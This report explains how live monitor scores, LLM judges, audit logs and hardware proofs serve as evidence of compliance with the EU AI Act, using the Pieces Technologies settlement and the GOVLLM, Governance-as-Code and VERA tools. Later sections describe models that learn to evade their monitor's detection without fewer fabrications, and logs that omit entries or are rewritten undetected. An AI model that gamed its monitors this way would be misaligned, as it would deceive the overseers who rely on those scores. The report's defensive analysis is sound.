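The standards were still late when the EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, and the Omnibus cites their delay as one of the main reasons for the new dates. It also tells the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together.

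Without a common method, providers can declare the same accuracy and mean different things. For example, one might declare 98% accuracy because 98% of its summaries contain no unsupported claim, and another because 98% of the individual claims in its summaries are supported. If each summary contains 20 claims and errors are independent, about a third of the second provider's summaries contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 2% of the first's.

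Companies also need to know which of these texts they have to follow:

| Text | Legal force | Relevance to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 12–15 | Binding from the new dates | Providers choose the metrics and have to justify them |
| Article 72 | Binding, with an unclear start date for some products | Providers have to collect and analyse performance data |
| Ban on sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Binding | General systems need safeguards that work |
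| Recitals of the Omnibus | Help to interpret the articles but create no separate duties | Guardrails and filters are examples of safeguards |
| Harmonised standards | Voluntary, with a legal advantage for those who follow them | They could define a common way to measure errors |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027 | It could suggest which data to collect |

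The Omnibus made the template voluntary by removing the Commission's power to impose a binding one. If the Commission publishes the template on the last permitted day, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use it before the main duties begin.

### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment inside their electronic records. It had announced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

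According to the law firm Troutman (2024), the company's website advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have needed the definitions of both terms to know whether they referred to different errors.

In a September 2024 announcement, the Office of the Texas Attorney General alleged that Pieces, a healthcare AI company, had made deceptive claims about the accuracy and safety of its software. The company was receiving live patient data from at least four large hospitals in the state. Attorney General Ken Paxton concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*. He relied on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which applies to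 false advertising in general. The act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement imposed none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

Pieces told The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the agreement concerned only that rate, and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case doesn't establish whether the advertised rate was true.

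The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state. If Pieces uses a metric in its advertising, it must either disclose clearly how it defines and calculates the metric (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or have an outside auditor substantiate the claim (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). Pieces also agreed to ensure that hospital staff know how far they can rely on the software. The agreement lasts five years, so it should run until about September 2029, although Pieces said the attorney general could rescind it on request after one year.

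These terms bind only Pieces, and they don't set a maximum hallucination rate or say how many outputs an auditor has to check. Disclosing the definition behind a figure helps a hospital understand the claim and ask better questions, but the figure can still be wrong. An audit could test it, but a convincing audit would have to check about 300,000 outputs even if none contained a severe error.

The number of errors a rate implies depends on how the rate is defined. If the unit is a summary, a rate of 1 per 100,000 would mean 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries. If the unit is a single claim and each summary contains 20 claims, the same rate would mean 1,080 errors, or one for every 5,000 summaries. A hospital would also need to know what counts as "severe", and whether the company counts errors before or after staff correct them.

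How the company finds the errors matters just as much. If it counts only those that a monitor flags and a doctor confirms, the advertised rate leaves out any errors the monitor missed. A careful reader should be able to spot this problem from a disclosure that describes the calculation, but would still need the monitor's recall to correct the rate.

Pieces also advertised that its software summarized and drafted notes so that doctors and nurses wouldn't have to. In the EU, a sales statement like that would help determine the software's intended purpose. From August 2028, a provider of similar software that counts as a high-risk medical device will generally have to tell EU hospitals how accurate the software is and which metrics were used to measure this, whether or not it advertises them.

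## What happens when monitor scores are used as compliance evidence?

An organisation can use live scores to detect changes in its system since the last audit. The scores become harder to trust when software converts them into a compliance rating, because someone has to translate the law into checks a monitor can run, and the monitor's results may be little better than chance. Choosing or training models by their scores can also make the models look better than they are. An outsider can rely on a log of scores only if it is complete and includes the results of human checks. Hardware proof that a monitor ran doesn't show that its result was correct.

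### Why a single assessment goes out of date

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) describe a company chatbot that searched 84,000 documents to give advice in a regulated field. The operator rebuilt the document index three times in six weeks, and the hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1% (about 16 answers to about 36), more than chance is likely to explain. Nobody reassessed the system. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the model hadn't changed. An assessment from before the first rebuild would have described a system with less than half the error rate.

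This is a good argument for retesting, but not specifically for live scores. Paul and Nandy's software detected the first rebuild by comparing fingerprints of the document collection, and the rise in errors appeared on a fixed set of test questions. Live scores add information when users start asking different questions. If people start asking a chatbot about tax instead of opening hours, its answers may get worse even though the operator has changed nothing, and a fixed set of test questions won't reveal the decline.

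### How GOVLLM turns scores into a compliance rating

In May 2026, the independent researcher Jehanne Dussert proposed a way to measure compliance continuously. *Who judges the judges?* describes her open-source program, GOVLLM, which rates each response on criteria such as transparency, data privacy and human oversight. Its judges are small language models, which give each criterion a score s between 0 and 1. The operator gives each criterion a weight w, and GOVLLM adds up the weighted scores:

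S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

GOVLLM combines a model's scores for a type of task into a weighted total, with weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a total of 0.77. Each criterion also has a minimum score. If the minimum for the third one is 0.5, GOVLLM stops sending that type of task to the model despite its total, so a high privacy score can't make up for poor human oversight. A person has to approve each model before it goes into use, and GOVLLM suspends a model if its score later falls below a set level.

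Several judges can also score the same response. GOVLLM then measures how far their totals differ, and refers the response to a person if the variance reaches a set limit:

σ² = average of (each judge's total − mean total)²

Totals of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.05, while totals of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a σ of 0.5. In one of Dussert's tests, σ was 0.467 because one judge gave a response 0 and another gave it 1. Dussert argues that such disagreement may mark a case where the law is unclear, and that averaging the scores would hide it. The disagreement may also mean that one of the judges is poor at scoring. In live use, GOVLLM assigns each criterion to a single judge, so the trigger has no second score to compare.

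The interface shows the user each response as the model writes it, and requests a score from GOVLLM only after the response is complete. GOVLLM therefore can't stop a bad response from reaching the user, but the score can affect which model receives later tasks.

### How often the judges were right

Dussert tested four judge models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on 49 pairs of prompts and responses. Each pair came with four yes-or-no questions about one criterion, for a total of 196 reference answers. In one pair, a user who takes an anticoagulant asks about ibuprofen. The response wrongly calls the combination safe and adds "I checked the drug interactions". According to the reference answers, the response violates transparency in four ways, including falsely suggesting human expertise and failing to recommend seeing a doctor.

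The judges answered the questions in three different orders. The table shows how often they agreed with the reference answers. The last column comes from a separate set of responses and shows how often a judge's stated reason clearly supported its own score.

| Judge | Original order | Reversed | Third order | Average | Reason supports score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% | 91.6% |
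| gemma3:4b | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| qwen3:1.7b | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% | 92.6% |
| mistral:7b | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 92.7% |

Changing the order had large effects on individual criteria. Phi4-mini's agreement on data privacy fell from 77.5% to 52.5%, although the questions and responses were the same. Under the same order, Gemma's agreement fell 25 points on transparency but rose at least 10 points on three other criteria. Each criterion had only nine or ten cases, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

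Dussert distinguishes a reliable judge, which is consistent, from a valid one, which detects real violations. Dussert points out that a judge that calls every response compliant is perfectly reliable but detects no violations. The distinction matters for a judge like Mistral, whose reasons supported its scores more often than any other judge's, but which agreed least with the reference answers.

The paper doesn't report what a judge that always answered "compliant" would have scored, but it prints 15 of the cases with their reference answers. "Compliant" is the right answer to 31 of the 60 questions in those cases, so that judge would score 51.7% on them, almost the same as Mistral's 51.5% on the full set. Mistral's agreement on each criterion was also identical in all three orders, as it would be if Mistral always gave the same answer. This doesn't prove that it did, because the full set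 may contain a different share of compliant answers, but Mistral's result is no evidence that it can detect violations.

Phi4-mini did better, but nearly a third of its answers were still wrong. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all four answers right for only 23% of responses. The true share is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster in difficult cases.

Dussert wrote both the questions and the reference answers, using guidance from regulators but without review by outside experts. Some of the answers are debatable. In one case, a tenant in France asks how to recover a deposit three months after it was due. The response suggests a formal letter and then a claim to a conciliation body or a court. Dussert's reference answer classifies this as recommending an irreversible action without a human check, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that a letter asking for money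 commits the tenant to very little. The agreement rates therefore measure agreement with one person's reading of the rules. Dussert acknowledges this and warns against using the scores in place of a formal legal audit.

The test also used different instructions from the live system. In the test, judges reasoned through each question and then answered yes or no. In live use, they give a score between 0 and 1 without reasoning, which is faster. Dussert has not compared those live scores with any reference answers, so the accuracy of the scores an operator would record is unknown.

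### Records with article numbers

Governance-as-Code mostly checks a system and its controls rather than individual responses. It runs 43 pass-or-fail checks before release, at release and during use. Each check logs its result and the related article of the AI Act, so an auditor can search the log by article.

Where the Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving a number, the provider has to calculate one:

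threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the pass rate the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider will tolerate, and the floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. With a baseline of 95%, a δ of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the threshold is 92%. If the provider had claimed only 91%, the threshold would be 90%, so claiming a lower pass rate can make the test easier to pass. The log records all three inputs and their sources, so an auditor can at least see how they were chosen and object.

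Paul and Nandy compared the framework with manual audits of two company systems by lawyers and engineers. The framework found all eight problems that the auditors had found in the advice chatbot and all four that they had found in a marketing text generator. With the framework, the chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing failed checks. Many of the problems were missing controls, which software can find without judging whether any answer is true. For example, staff reviewed only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, and nobody had tested it with hostile prompts.

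The comparison doesn't show what both methods missed, and Paul and Nandy don't report how often a check failed where the auditors saw no problem. A pass also applies only to what was tested. The marketing system's filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of claims designed to mislead without being literally false. A log containing only the first result would be accurate, but it would not show that misleading claims got through, even with an article number added.

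### Scores that open onto their tests

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery et al., 2026) addresses a problem at the bank BNP Paribas, where the people who approve a model are not the engineers who test it. When one reviewer asked which tests lay behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log for ten responses. VERA is a dashboard that lets reviewers open each score to see the tests that produced it and an example of the model's answers. Exported results identify the test run they came from. The scores come from benchmarks that staff run before deployment, not from live traffic.

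VERA's own summary score shows why a reviewer needs those details. Its "Trust Factor" combines four scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

100 × (0.35 × cyber resilience + 0.25 × toxicity + 0.20 × privacy + 0.20 × robustness)

Mistral 7B had the highest total of the four models, 67.0. All four had the same privacy score, 0.728, because the privacy check scans a set of made-up bank documents instead of the model's output. All four also scored 1.000 for robustness, because VERA had to use a simpler substitute for the intended test. Those two scores account for 34.6 of Mistral's 67.0 points and can't distinguish the models. VERA now labels substitute tests, after a reviewer at the bank mistook one for the real measurement.

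Quériaux and colleagues tested whether people could read the results, but not whether the scores were right. Ten participants answered 42 of 60 questions correctly with the VERA dashboard, compared with 27 of 60 using the raw files. They all used the raw files first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Nine of them were AI researchers rather than compliance staff. With VERA, participants were worse at counting how many benchmarks had run, because the dashboard groups benchmarks by requirement. None of the four model runs informed a decision about whether to release a model.

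| System | What it checks | When | What its developers tested | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOVLLM | Completed responses | During use | Agreement between judges and one author's answers | Accuracy of the live scores |
| Governance-as-Code | Data, controls and system behaviour | Before release, at release and during use | Agreement with the findings of manual audits | False alarms, and problems both methods missed |
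| VERA | Performance on benchmarks | Before deployment | How well people read the results | Whether the scores predict behaviour in use |

Statements about commercial compliance monitors are claims by their makers unless the makers publish comparable tests. A buyer should ask for the error rates, the test cases, the reference answers and the name of whoever wrote them.

### Picking the best score

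An operator may score several models and deploy the one that does best. The chosen model's score overstates its quality, because the best score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose ten models all make errors in 5% of their outputs, and people check 200 outputs from each. By chance, the lowest error rate among the ten samples will average about 2.8%. If the operator reports that figure as the chosen model's error rate, it will understate the true rate by almost half.

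Larger samples reduce this bias. With 2,000 checks per model, the lowest rate will average about 4.3%. A fresh sample from the chosen model removes the bias, because luck in the first sample doesn't carry over to the second.

If a monitor detects one model's fabrications more reliably than another's, collecting more data will make a comparison of their flag rates look more certain without correcting the bias. Suppose model A fabricates 5% of the names and dates it gives, and the monitor flags 70% of those fabrications. Model B fabricates 6%, but its fabrications are more plausible and the monitor flags only 40% of them. If the monitor also wrongly flags 10% of the genuine names and dates from each model, it flags 13.0% of all A's names and dates and 11.8% of B's. An operator who picks the model with the lower flag rate will choose B, which fabricates more.

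GOVLLM automatically sends each type of task to the model with the best compliance score. In Dussert's benchmark, the average scores of the four models ranged only from 0.913 to 0.928. With judges as weak as those in the test, such small gaps may reflect the judges' preferences more than the models' compliance.

An alternative rule in GOVLLM also rewards improvement:

α × current score + (1 − α) × recent change in score

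With α at 0.5, a model with a steady score of 0.90 gets 0.45. A model that has risen from 0.80 to 0.88 gets 0.48 and wins, although its current score is lower. If the 0.80 was just an unlucky reading, the second model wins only because of that reading. Dussert has not yet compared this rule with the simpler one on live traffic.

Choosing the best judges causes the same problem. Dussert assigned each criterion to the judge that had agreed most with the reference answers. This panel reached 72.6% agreement, compared with 69.1% for phi4-mini, the best single judge, but she chose the judges and scored the panel on the same 49 cases. Nearly all of the gain came from the transparency criterion, which had only ten cases. A fairer test would choose the judges on some cases and score them on others. The *GovLLM* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools gives the gain over the best single judge as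 10.9 points, but in Dussert's paper that is the gain over the average of the four judges, and the gain over the best one is 3.5 points.

### Tuning a system against its own monitor

A monitor also becomes weaker evidence when an operator uses it to improve the system. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are bad, and a monitor catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The program replaces each flagged answer with a new draft until one passes, then releases that one. Of 1,000 first drafts, 855 good answers and 15 bad ones pass, so 1.7% of passing answers are bad. The share is the same in later rounds if each new draft is independent of the last.

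The monitor is a good safeguard here because it cuts the error rate by about two-thirds. But every released answer has a passing score, so a log of released answers would show no alarms even though 1.7% of those answers were bad. The operator should also keep the scores of rejected drafts and have people check a sample of what users received.

A model trained to get better scores may also learn to avoid alarms without making fewer errors. Suppose a model fabricates 50 of every 1,000 names and dates, and the monitor catches 35 of them. After training, the monitor catches only 14. The model may now fabricate only 20, with the monitor still catching 70% of them, or it may still fabricate 50, in a form that the monitor catches only 28% of the time. Reviewers who look only at flagged text will confirm 14 fabrications in both cases, so they cannot tell which one happened.

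The result of training a model against a monitor depends on what the monitor measures. Janiak and colleagues found that some hallucination detectors mostly track answer length. Training against one of those could produce shorter answers that are no more accurate. Choosing between versions of the system's instructions can have a similar effect. If developers try 50 versions and keep the one with the fewest alarms, they also select for whatever the monitor misses.

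An operator can limit the damage by keeping a separate set of human checks, or a second monitor, that developers never use for training or selection. If the main monitor raises fewer alarms but the separate checks find as many errors as before, the system has probably adapted to its monitor. A second monitor that shares the first one's weaknesses would miss this, so human checks are safer. The papers on GOVLLM, Governance-as-Code and VERA don't test for this effect.

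### What a log entry needs

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes what compliance guides expect an audit record to contain. The fields include the identity of the AI agent, the person who authorised it, the data it used, the action it took, the result of any policy check and a timestamp that can't be changed unnoticed. The software should also write each record when the event happens, instead of reconstructing it later. These fields help to trace an action, but an outsider needs more to interpret a monitor's score:

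| What to record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, monitor, instructions and source documents | The same score can mean something different after any of them changes |
| The threshold, and who changed it, when and why | A higher threshold reduces alarms without improving the system |
| Scores of unflagged outputs as well as flagged ones | An auditor can apply a different threshold and draw a random sample |
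| Outputs with no score, and the reason | A missing score is not a pass |
| Results of human checks, and how someone chose the outputs | Checks of flagged outputs alone can't show what the monitor missed |
| Protection against alteration | The operator may have a reason to change an unfavourable record |

If alarms fall from 13% of outputs in March to 8% in April, an outsider has to know whether someone raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 in between. The outsider can apply the old threshold to April's outputs if the log contains every score, but not if it contains only "pass" and "fail". The outsider also has to know whether the monitor's version changed, because an update can change the scores even if the threshold stays the same.

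For each human check, the log should also record who checked the output, what they compared it with, and whether they saw the monitor's score first, because a low score may make a checker less careful. With that information and a random sample, an outsider can correct the flag rate for the monitor's mistakes.

Small gaps in coverage can make the overall error rate much less certain. Suppose 2% of outputs have no score because the monitor timed out, and human checks of the other 98% find an error rate of 1%. The overall error rate could be anywhere from just under 1% to just under 3%, because every unscored output might be wrong. The unscored outputs may well be worse than average if timeouts are more common for long or complicated answers. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by sampling from all outputs for human checks, including those without a score.

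GOVLLM shows how such gaps can arise. It normally adds a message naming the governance rules in force to the model's instructions, but if it can't reach the stored settings, the conversation goes ahead without the message. The user's interface requests the scores, so responses that another program obtained directly might go unscored. A trustworthy log would record each of these failures.

### Protecting the log

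Operators usually protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. An auditor who recomputes the chain will notice the mismatch.

However, as *AuditWeave* (2026) points out, someone who controls the storage could change the entry and recompute all the later fingerprints. The operator can guard against this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an independent timestamping service, because a rewritten chain would no longer match the copy held there. AuditWeave, a tool for recording AI-assisted work, leaves this step for future versions. It also assumes that the software recorded events accurately, since a chain can prove that the log has always contained a score of 0.1 but not that the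 monitor gave that score.

A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that nobody made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) compares a system that never breaks a rule with one that breaks it once and whose operator leaves that event out. The two logs are identical and all their signatures are valid, so no inspection of the log can tell them apart. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

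It is easier to prove from a monitor's log that a violation occurred than to prove that there were none. One authenticated response containing a patient's name can show that a system broke a rule against disclosing names, but to show that it never did, an auditor must know that the log is complete as well as that every entry is harmless. An independent count of responses would help the auditor check for missing entries. If the company that delivers the responses counts 1,000,000 and the log contains 997,000, then 3,000 are missing.

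An outsider may also need to verify a log that contains confidential text. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes log entries made up of a fixed number of fingerprints, all of the same length. Entries of varying length can reveal information, since a long one might correspond to a long clinical note. The operator still has to store the original text and sources securely, because a fingerprint can't be used to judge whether an answer was true. When an auditor asks for a particular answer, they can use its fingerprint to check that the operator has handed over the same text that the log refers to.

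### Proving that a guardrail ran

The reliability of signed logs depends on the software that writes them, so some researchers use hardware to prove which software ran. Jin and colleagues do this for a guardrail, providing a new signed document with each response. The guardrail is part of a public program that also runs the developer's private AI agent, so users can check the guardrail without seeing how the agent works. A user would notice if a response came without its document, but a regulator who sees only the developer's collection of documents would not know that one was missing.

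The proof still requires trust in other parties. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signature depends on a key in the processor, and that the manufacturer vouches for this key. The checker also needs an up-to-date list of the fingerprints of approved software. With an old list, the checker could accept a guardrail that its developer has replaced because of a serious fault.

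Another approach, described in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), uses mathematical proofs that are meant to keep a commercial model's weights, hidden instructions and private reasoning secret. The target is for an honest service to miss a proof for at most about one response in a million (2⁻²⁰). The service creates the proofs in the background, so users don't have to wait, but they may read a response before its proof exists. The design also includes a public record of outages, which could help an auditor explain missing proofs.

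Both approaches verify how a score was computed, not whether it is correct. Suppose a model writes 50 fabricated names and dates, and a monitor with 70% recall misses 15 of them. A perfect proof system would supply valid proofs for all 15, because the approved monitor did process the text and give it a low score. The proofs would show that nobody swapped the monitor, skipped the check or changed the score, but the monitor's recall would still be 70%.

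Proofs can also be valid when the monitor tests for the wrong thing. For example, if a hospital offers proofs from a toxicity filter as evidence that its summaries are accurate, every proof can be valid even if every summary is wrong.
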